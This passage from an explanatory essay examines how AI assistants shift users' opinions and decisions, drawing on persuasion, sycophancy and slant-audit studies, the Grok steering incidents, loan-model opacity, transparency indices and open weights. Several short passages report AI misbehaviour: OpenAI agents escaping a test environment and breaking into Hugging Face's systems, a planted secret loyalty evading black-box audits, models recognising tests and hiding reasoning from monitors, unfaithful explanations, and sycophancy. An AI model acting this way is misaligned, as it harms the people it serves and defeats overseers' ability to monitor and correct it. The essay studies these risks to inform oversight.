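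The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more and faster. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

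The AI also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision. If the switches in the voter example faded at the same rate, about 118,000 of the 800,000 would remain, and the margin would change by roughly a quarter of a point. A single slanted conversation in spring would therefore matter little in an autumn election. But people consult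 an assistant many times, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which such systems could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns could buy better persuasion than their opponents. Alternatively, if everyone had equal access to the best systems, the companies that supply them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. More equal access would address the first problem but not the second. The researchers also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. That seems right, provided suppliers allow their models to be used to argue for those groups' positions.

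### Advisers that don't announce a cause

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a situation closer to the voter example, in which people take the assistant to be neutral. They instructed versions of GPT-3.5 to take a liberal, conservative or neutral line, and had 299 Democrats and Republicans use them without being told about the slant. In one task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then made a final decision.

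Democrats who got the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. The conversations averaged about five exchanges.

The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in what they emphasised. The conservative model's responses focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's focused on fairness and vulnerable residents. This resembles the choice of whether to open with the tram's cost or its passengers.

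In another task, people asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 81% first asked what the topic was, as they might ask a search engine. Slanted answers changed opinions in this task too, though not in every group. On topics that liberals tend to support, the model instructed to be neutral unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so such an instruction evidently doesn't guarantee that answers won't influence opinions.

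The experiment used an old model with a strong slant and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. It shows that a slant can change decisions, but is little help in estimating how many votes a subtle slant would change.

Assistants can also influence people by helping them write. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied 2,582 people who wrote about social issues, some with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the tool held views closer to the side it favoured, and most hadn't noticed the bias.

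The research came out in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same view. The researchers think this is because people partly write the biased opinion themselves, and writing an opinion can lead someone to hold it.

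*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how this happens through interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed the suggested ones. They felt fully in control because they could edit every word. They could reject any suggestion, but it was harder for them to notice when the tool had kept them from having an idea of their own.

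AI-assisted writing can also mislead its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes the way readers perceive writers and the writers' opinions. If an assistant makes a thousand residents' letters about the tram sound angrier than the residents are, the council will misjudge public opinion, even if no resident has changed her mind.

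### Flattery and the quality of decisions

Many models tend to be sycophantic, which means they agree with users, praise them and supply arguments for what they already want to do. This could weaken any influence that moves all users in the same direction. If a sycophantic assistant strengthens the views of both tram supporters and opponents, the city becomes more divided, but the result of the vote may not change.

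Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this happens. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after talking to an AI model or without it. The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it.

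Talking to the model nevertheless narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. Even a version instructed to be much more flattering didn't widen the gap compared with no AI, and people liked it less than the ordinary model.

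The ordinary model also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. The other tasks had no correct answer to check against, but participants felt more confident that they had chosen well. People probably did better because even a flattering reply usually mentioned something they hadn't considered.

This is good evidence against the idea that assistants mostly tell people what they want to hear and so make their decisions worse. It also supports a key step in the influence mechanism, because people who disagreed made more similar choices after consulting the same model. That is welcome when the model is right, but if it is wrong about a mortgage or a tram, its users will tend to make the same mistake.

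Real conversations include more delicate matters than these tasks. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, and distinguished three kinds:

- Distorted beliefs: Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory that someone is persecuting him.
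- Distorted values: Claude tells a user that her partner is toxic, and she adopts the verdict in place of her own.
- Distorted actions: Claude writes a message to end a relationship, and the user sends it word for word.

The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted values in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at about one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Even a rate of one in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 conversations a day in a service that handles 100 million.

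These figures are limited because several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, an AI model classified the conversations, and a transcript can show a risk without showing what the user did next. In most cases, users asked Claude what to think or do and accepted the answer without Claude pushing them. They also rated these conversations more favourably than others, which gives a provider that optimises for approval a reason not to discourage such conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't want extra flattery, but they were dividing small sums of money, and someone asking whether her husband is the problem may want it more.

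Some people hand over decisions entirely to an AI system, and a provider that wanted to influence them would meet very little resistance. This does not give Anthropic a political result that it wants.

### Can owners steer, and do they?

The experiments support the claim that AI systems can shift people's decisions. The claims that owners can steer what a widely used system tells people, and that they do so to gain power, need separate evidence.

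A 2025 incident at Elon Musk's company xAI showed how easily an owner can steer an AI system, and how badly it can go. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on the social network X, which Musk also controls. On 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission so that it would respond in a particular way on a political topic. The company promised tighter controls and published its prompts.

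In early July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a separate software update that, for 16 hours, had given Grok old instructions to match the tone of users' posts. A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had inferred who owned it and searched for the company's position. Apparently nobody had told it to do this, and xAI changed the prompt to stop it.

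These incidents show that a few lines of text can change what an AI system tells everyone who uses it. They are weaker evidence that owners steer their systems to gain power. An employee made the May change without permission, if xAI's account is right, and the posts about Hitler only embarrassed the company.

A less spectacular episode is better evidence. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, although about a third had moved to the left. Musk had publicly set out to bring a widely used system closer to his own opinions,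 and had some success. There is no evidence that he wanted more than what he considered a correct answer, but people who shape others' opinions usually think they are correcting them. There is also no evidence of how many users changed their minds because of the changes to Grok.

Researchers can compare companies by auditing their AI systems for political slant. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. In each, an imaginary user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and twice pressed for a direct answer. The topics included abortion, climate change and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

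On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and hardly anyone else, though it didn't adopt their views.
- xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

All six adapted to the user on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion could have adapted too but were following some kind of policy.

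In the voter example, a system that refuses has little influence. One that agrees with everybody may make its users more certain without changing the margin much. One that agrees with conservatives but steers liberals towards the centre shifts voters as a whole to the right. Timoneda found that Grok 3 had accommodated liberals on abortion too, but that Grok 4.3 no longer did. Users who didn't compare the versions couldn't have known about the change.

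Companies also run their own audits. OpenAI tests about 500 prompts, each in five versions with a different slant, and Anthropic asks models to argue opposite positions and compares the results. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above two of Anthropic's own models. This is consistent with Timoneda's findings about the later Grok 4.3, because a model can argue both sides equally well when asked and still agree more readily with one kind of user.

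An audit can't show why a model leans politically. Timoneda cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of a political questionnaire, and another in which models that leaned left on questionnaires voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. It is unlikely that so many companies planned the same slant. More plausible causes are the text that all the models are trained on and the people who rate their answers. But if a company reads such an audit and leaves the lean in place, it has chosen to keep it.

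Owners can steer their AI systems, and in one well-documented case an owner has done so to suit his opinions. None of the evidence shows a company swinging an election or winning a vote on regulation this way.

### Sceptical users, newspapers and search engines

People may discount advice if they distrust its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had three exchanges to talk Americans out of a misconception about economics. It was less persuasive when people believed it had a political bias. An assistant with a reputation for partisanship would therefore lose some of its influence, and perhaps many of its users.

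But people don't always suspect that an adviser is biased, and suspecting it doesn't always protect them. In the budget experiment, only 54% of the people given a slanted model recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no significant evidence that recognising it protected them, though their sample was small enough to have missed a moderate benefit. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly harder to influence. Even explicit warnings failed to protect people who used the autocomplete tool. Telling people that an adviser is against their party probably makes them more careful than telling them that it might be biased in some way.

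Limited attention may protect people better than scepticism does. Participants were paid for their conversations with debaters and AI models, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would discuss rail policy for that long in their free time. But the tram resident has asked for advice, so the assistant already has her attention.

Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines influenced people long before chatbots did. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000 in towns where cable television carried Fox News. Fisher and colleagues cite their estimate that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The 2% in the voter example looks modest by comparison. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could shift the preferences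 of undecided voters by 20% or more, though many of their participants were judging foreign politicians they knew little about. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* extended this research to voice assistants, which usually give one answer instead of a list.

AI is therefore a new case of an old problem, and that is a reason to take it seriously, since democracies have long worried about who owns the press. But anyone can read a newspaper's front page, including rival papers and the politicians it attacks, while an assistant answers each user privately. An assistant can also reply when a user objects, which a newspaper can't do. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were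 not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how long and informative it is.

An assistant also advises on far more than politics. People can ask it to check a lease, explain a blood test or draft a letter, which viewers don't usually ask of Fox News.

### When good advice increases autonomy

Someone who changes her vote after learning that the tram would cost twice as much as she thought is still in control of her decision, and she has made it with better information. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this is common, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a person who would otherwise have relied on a campaign leaflet may well decide more freely with an assistant,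 even a slightly biased one.

A system that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so influence alone isn't the problem. One reasonable test is whether the user would still accept the advice if she knew how the system had chosen it. She probably wouldn't mind that the assistant left out a fact because it was trivial, but she would mind if it left out the buses because the provider had invested in the tram.

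Good advice also makes later influence easier. A provider whose assistant is excellent gains more users, who check its answers less, and the provider can change the assistant's behaviour long after people have come to rely on it. A resident whose assistant has been right about her lease, her taxes and her medicine has good reason to believe what it says about the tram. A slant in the answers of an assistant that was usually wrong would affect few people, because the assistant would soon lose its users.

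## Why people cannot check a system merely by using it

Using an assistant more often doesn't help people much to notice a slight slant in its answers.

Suppose a baker who wants to open a shop asks an AI assistant to help her apply for a £20,000 loan. The assistant improves her business plan and tells her that she has a good chance. The lender uses the same model, through an API, to read applications and recommend decisions. The model recommends refusing her because she has changed jobs often, although people who do so repay as reliably as anyone else. The lender follows the recommendation. The baker and the lender both use the model every day and find it helpful, but neither knows that it marks down applicants for changing jobs often.

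### Four kinds of opacity

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a model can be opaque to a baker who uses it and much less opaque to its provider. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results.

One reason is deliberate secrecy. The provider may keep its training data from competitors, and the lender may hide its instructions to the model so that applicants can't tailor their plans to them. Müller calls it "shallow opacity" when an institution could find out its system's reasons but doesn't share them. His example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided". He sees this as a use of power, because the bank chooses what the customer learns.

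People may also lack the technical knowledge to understand what they see. Even if the lender sent the baker all its code, she probably couldn't read it, though a friend who programs might find something in it.

The third reason is that AI systems can be too complex for even experts to understand. Burrell examined a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits and found that it had not divided the task into steps a person might use, such as looking for a loop or a straight stroke. Language models are far larger. Müller distinguishes the opacity that experts face today from "deep opacity", which no expert could remove. Research may reduce the first kind.

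Burrell's list leaves out isolation. Each user sees only her own conversations, so the baker sees one chat and one refusal. Even if every refusal from the lender came with a plausible explanation, the penalty for changing jobs would show up only in a comparison of thousands of applications. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system. The developer's staff know most about its workings, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't occur in controlled tests. But users can't study many people's conversations together, while a provider can if its terms let it keep them.

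### Detecting, attributing and contesting power

The case against relying on use as a safeguard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To limit a company's power over their decisions, people have to detect when the company uses it, attribute the effects to the company, and contest them.
2. Using the company's system doesn't enable people to do any of these things.
3. The longer people use a system, the more they depend on it.
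4. Access to an opaque system can therefore make people more dependent on a company without giving them any power over it.

The first premise is too strong, because customers can limit a company's power by leaving, even if they don't know what it did to them. The baker can apply to another lender. Suppose five lenders each refuse 40% of applicants like her. The chance that all five refuse her is about 1% if they decide independently, but 40% if they all follow the same model with the same instructions. Real lenders would fall in between, since they have different rules and records. Leaving protects people only if the other lenders decide differently, and a refused applicant can't easily find out whether they do.

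People don't always need to identify the source of a fault either. A court could hold the lender responsible for an unfair refusal whether the fault came from the lender's instructions or the provider's training. The lender would then have a strong reason to find out which.

### What one refusal tells the baker

People can detect some faults by using a system. If the assistant invents a grant for new bakeries, the baker will find out when she tries to apply. A slight penalty is much harder to detect, because a single case is weak evidence.

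Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants with steady job histories and 54% of equally reliable applicants who have changed jobs often. The baker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model penalizes frequent job changes. It would refuse 40% of people like her without the penalty and 46% with it. After the model refuses her, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 46/(46 + 40), or about 53%.

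Somebody with many applications could do far better. A common formula for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The figure 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real gap. For approval rates of 60% and 54%, n is about 1,060. If the gap were 3 percentage points, n would be about 4,200. The lender could collect that many applications, but it would also have to think to check job histories. A 6-point gap would deny loans to an additional 6,000 of every 100,000 applicants who had changed jobs often.

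Users can look beyond their own cases by comparing results, but the comparison may mislead them. In 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, even though they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The couples had good reason to be suspicious, but testing their suspicion required access to the bank's records, which the regulator had.

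People can compare a system's answers more easily when it gives them in public, which helped people notice Grok's strange remarks about South Africa. Most assistants answer in private, and people can be content with a worse result if they never see a better one. For example, the Anthropic employees whose agents ran on a weaker model rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

The baker could also experiment by asking the assistant to assess her plan a hundred times, with her real job history and with a steadier one. Being able to do this is a benefit of broad access, and Timoneda's audit of political slant used a similar method on a larger scale. But she would be testing the assistant with its own system prompt. The lender's version has different instructions and may also have her credit record, so it could penalize her job history even if the assistant does not.

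Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but less reliable. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. If a model penalised the baker for changing jobs, its explanation might similarly cite her sales forecast instead. The lender could honestly pass on this explanation, and the baker might spend months improving her forecast.

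### Who caused the refusal

Even if the baker detected the penalty, she would not know who had caused it, because the refusal letter would be the same in each case. The model might have learned it from its training text, or from people who rated its answers and favoured steady careers. The lender's system prompt might tell the model to prefer "stable" applicants. A software firm that built the lender's application form might have given job history too much weight.

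*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can reach. A company that deploys someone else's model has its own prompts and records, but not the weights or the training data. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more. In the baker's case, knowledge might be divided like this:

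| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Her own chats and the refusal | Other applications, the lender's instructions, the model's weights |
| Lender | Its instructions, its applicants' files and the model's recommendations | The model's weights and training data, other lenders' results |
| Provider | The weights, the training data and often records of use | Which applicants later repaid |
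| Outside regulator | Inputs and outputs | Anything more, unless the lender or provider cooperates |

The lender could investigate this itself by removing the word "stable" from its system prompt and rerunning a thousand old applications. If the gap disappeared, the word would probably be the cause. If it remained, the lender would have to ask the software firm or the provider, and they may not want to say. The second premise is less true of a business customer than of the baker, because the business writes some of the instructions and sees many cases.

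### A way to contest it, and the cost of leaving

Even if the baker proved that the provider's training had caused the penalty, her account with the assistant would let her rate an answer badly or cancel, but not change the model or get the loan. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) lists what people need after an unfair automated refusal: the reason, a way to complain, a correction and, if necessary, compensation. A subscription provides none of these. In the United States, lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, whether or not the applicants have ever used AI, and the official sample form includes "length of employment" as one possible reason.

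The premise about dependence is the least certain. A person who uses AI to check her spelling can easily stop. But if the lender has dismissed the loan officers who used to read applications, after a few years nobody there may remember how to assess a bakery. The lender would then find it hard to judge the model's recommendations, and harder still to do without them. It could avoid this by having two or three officers decide a random sample of cases without the model. That would cost money, but it would preserve the skill and give the lender decisions to compare with the model's.

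Access doesn't always deepen dependence, then, but it can do so without anyone noticing a loss of control, because the system keeps working well.

### What companies disclose

Companies could reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy by publishing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with a point for each piece of information a company disclosed adequately. The indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The 2025 edition is the third and most recent.

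| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The large fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the editions aren't directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter and added 55 new ones. All 14 companies submitted reports about themselves in 2024, but only 7 of 13 did in 2025, so the researchers had to search for information about the other 6. A change of method also caused part of the rise from 2023 to 2024, because companies could use their reports to publish information they hadn't disclosed before.

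Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. IBM's result is evidence against the view that an AI company can't disclose much without hurting its business, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

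Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models, earning an average of 9.2 of the 34 points for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many of these points as the others. The lender could choose a fairly transparent supplier, but the baker probably uses an assistant from one of the less transparent companies. Publishing a model's weights didn't guarantee a good score, since Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all done so and averaged only 30.

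Even a perfect score would not show the baker what the lender had told the model, because the indicator on system prompts covers only the default prompt for at least one of the provider's channels. Wan and colleagues also replaced older indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement of usage rules and allow appeals. The new ones cover how often companies enforce the rules and how the rules vary by region. As a result, the Index, though a good measure of what companies disclose, now measures even less of what people can do in response.

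### What auditors learn with more access

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine the weights and the calculations the model makes for each answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. It notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, and that developers decide whether to grant it.

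Intermediate levels of access are also useful. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that auditors can make more accurate estimates if they see the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. Suppose the model answers each loan application with a single word, and changing the baker's job history raises the probability of "refuse" from 40% to 46%. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about a thousand runs of each version to be fairly confident of the difference, while one who sees the probabilities can read it immediately.

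In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what access, data and compute each contribute to an audit. They trained small neural networks to perform three auditing tasks, and varied the networks' access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, like the gap in loan approvals. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the auditors 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates more than deeper access to the models did. An outsider who could submit enough test applications could therefore probably find the penalty for changing jobs without seeing inside the model.

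In another task, the auditors had to detect cheating by telling whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive in this task. A lender might cheat in a similar way by showing a regulator the recommendation for a stronger application than the baker's.

The last task was to spot lies told by four large language models. One layer of internal access was crucial, and further layers added little. Deeper access didn't always help the auditors spot kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, but more computing power did.

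Most of the models in these tests were tiny and worked on artificial data, so the results don't show how many queries an audit of a real lender would need. They do suggest that regulators should decide what they want to find out before arguing about access. A provider that won't reveal its model's internals could offer many more free queries, which might be enough for a fairness audit but not for one that has to rule out cheating by the provider.

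Hidden purposes are harder to find than unequal averages. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reports that audits by conversation alone largely missed a secret loyalty the researchers had planted in a model, while inspecting the training data could reveal it. Newer models may also give auditors less evidence. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which makes it harder to monitor.

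Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even black-box access to extract training data, which may include private information, or to copy some of a model's abilities. But a company under investigation shouldn't decide those limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, which Goyal and colleagues describe, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They had far better access than any user, but OpenAI still controlled much of what they could find and tell the public.

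### Doctors and engineers are opaque too

Most patients can't follow their surgeon's reasoning, and few passengers know why a plane stays up. Müller cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people hold AI to a double standard, since humans aren't very good at explaining their decisions either. A loan officer might also unknowingly distrust people who change jobs often.

A model is easier to check than the loan officer in one respect. The lender can give it the same 10,000 applications twice, changing only the job histories, which would be impractical with a loan officer. The baker may be better off with an opaque model than with a prejudiced official whom nobody tests.

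Patients rely on surgeons partly because surgery usually works, and partly because other people can detect a surgeon's mistakes, attribute them and contest them on the patient's behalf. A surgeon needs a licence and has to keep records, which other doctors can examine if a patient dies. A patient can get a second opinion from somebody who trained elsewhere, and can sue. The comparison shows that users don't need to understand an AI system themselves, but it doesn't show that using the system protects them, since having many operations wouldn't protect a patient from a bad surgeon.

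The comparison with a surgeon is also limited because one provider's mistake can affect the customers of many lenders, whereas a careless surgeon harms only her own patients. The baker also cannot get an independent second opinion from her assistant, because it uses the same model that recommended the refusal.

### Testing outputs without knowing the workings

Another objection is that people can judge what something does without knowing how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and scientists didn't work out how it reduced pain and inflammation until the 1970s, but doctors could still learn what it did by observing its effects on many patients. Similarly, a regulator doesn't need to understand a model's weights to find out whether it recommends loans fairly.

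This objection is largely right, and Goyal and colleagues' fairness results support it. But a tester needs many cases and a reliable record of the outcomes. Drug companies have to run trials and report the results, whereas one patient who takes an aspirin and feels better has learned very little about whether the drug works.

Testing is harder when somebody wants to cheat. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution without seeing the software, because they measured exhaust on ordinary roads, which Volkswagen didn't control.

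A dishonest provider of a hosted model could recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and by examining decisions a lender has already made about real people. They still can't test for a secret loyalty unless they think of the circumstances in which it would affect the model's behaviour.

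### When disclosure changes nothing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system and still be unable to hold it accountable. If disclosure can't lead to consequences, they argued, it may change nothing, and people who see wrongdoing go unpunished may become more cynical. A company can also hide an important fact in thousands of pages. And disclosure often leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it.

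Suppose the baker's lender admits in a published report that its model's approval rate is 6 percentage points lower for people who have changed jobs often. The baker now knows about the penalty and who applied it, but if no law forbids it and every other lender uses the same model, she can do no more about it than before.

Transparency is still useful, because people who can act often lack the information they need. A regulator could use the lender's report to order a change, a rival lender could use it to win good customers, and a journalist could ask the provider about it. The report might also help the baker persuade other applicants to complain with her. She needs someone who has both the report and the authority to change the decision, so whether disclosure shifts power depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

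### The kinds of opacity that matter most for power

Opacity gives power to anyone who can see something important that the people affected can't. Secrecy creates this advantage most directly. If the provider finds the penalty for changing jobs and says nothing, it knows something about the baker's application that she doesn't, and it can keep the penalty, remove it or sell a version of the system without it.

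Users' isolation from one another matters almost as much. Each user sees only her own conversations, while the provider may be able to compare millions, so it can learn how its model affects people long before they do. The provider would keep this advantage even if it published all its code.

People's lack of technical knowledge matters less when they can rely on experts who don't work for the provider. The baker doesn't need to read code if a consumer group or regulator can read it for her. The provider gains power from this lack of knowledge when it employs nearly everybody who understands the system, or when it decides which outsiders may examine the system.

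The case is different when a system is too complex for even its provider to understand. If nobody knows about a penalty, the baker still loses her loan, but nobody is using the penalty to gain power. Complexity can still help someone who has planted a secret loyalty, because others will struggle to find it. Companies can also use complexity as an excuse. A lender may well be right that nobody can explain the model's recommendations, but it can still count how many people the model turns down, publish the figures and let somebody else check them.

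## What openness adds to access

Figures about a model's decisions help outsiders judge it, but nobody can use them to run the model without its owner.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to turn doctors' notes into letters that patients can understand. After two years, the provider replaces the model with one whose letters leave out side effects more often. The hospital can complain or look for another supplier. If the provider had published the old model's weights, the hospital could have kept using it, on its own computers or on rented ones.

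### What each published layer lets people do

A developer can publish some parts of a system and keep others, and each part helps the hospital in a different way.

| Published layer | What it lets the hospital do | What the hospital still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, keep it and train it further | See what the model learned from |
| Code | Make the model work properly and, if the code covers training, see how the developer trained it | Repeat the training without the data |
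| Training data | Search for what the model read, and rebuild the model if it also has the code | Rebuild it without a great deal of computing power |
| Documentation | Learn how to use the model and where it fails | Confirm the developer's claims without testing them |
| Licence | Use, change and share the other layers legally | Make the developer publish anything more |

Weights give the hospital the most independence. With them, it could also train the old model on a few thousand of its best letters.

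Further training can undo the developer's choices too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users found the Chinese model DeepSeek would not discuss Tiananmen Square. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model that would discuss it. If R1 had been available only as a hosted model, users would have had to ask DeepSeek to change it.

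Open weights also let researchers modify and study a model more freely than they could a closed one, though its billions of numbers remain hard to interpret. Training data can help explain a model's errors. If the letters recommend an outdated dose, for example, the hospital could search the data for old guidelines.

Documentation is easy to undervalue. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very large model called Kimi K3. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends stricter instructions for work with firm limits. A hospital would want to know this before using the model to send letters.

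### Degrees of release

In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who studies how developers release AI, arranged the options along a gradient with six levels. At the closed end, only the developer can use the system. The next levels are gradual release, use through the developer's website, use through an API, and download. At the open end, the developer publishes everything. For the hospital, the most important step is from an API to a download, because the provider can't withdraw a model that the hospital has downloaded. Going from a download to full publication mostly helps people who want to study the model or build another.

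The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Smith and colleagues explain that it requires people to be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers don't have to publish all their training data, but they must describe it in sufficient detail. Critics of this exception argue that data does for a model what source code does for a program. Its defenders cite privacy and copyright. For example, a developer that trained a model on patients' records could hardly publish them.

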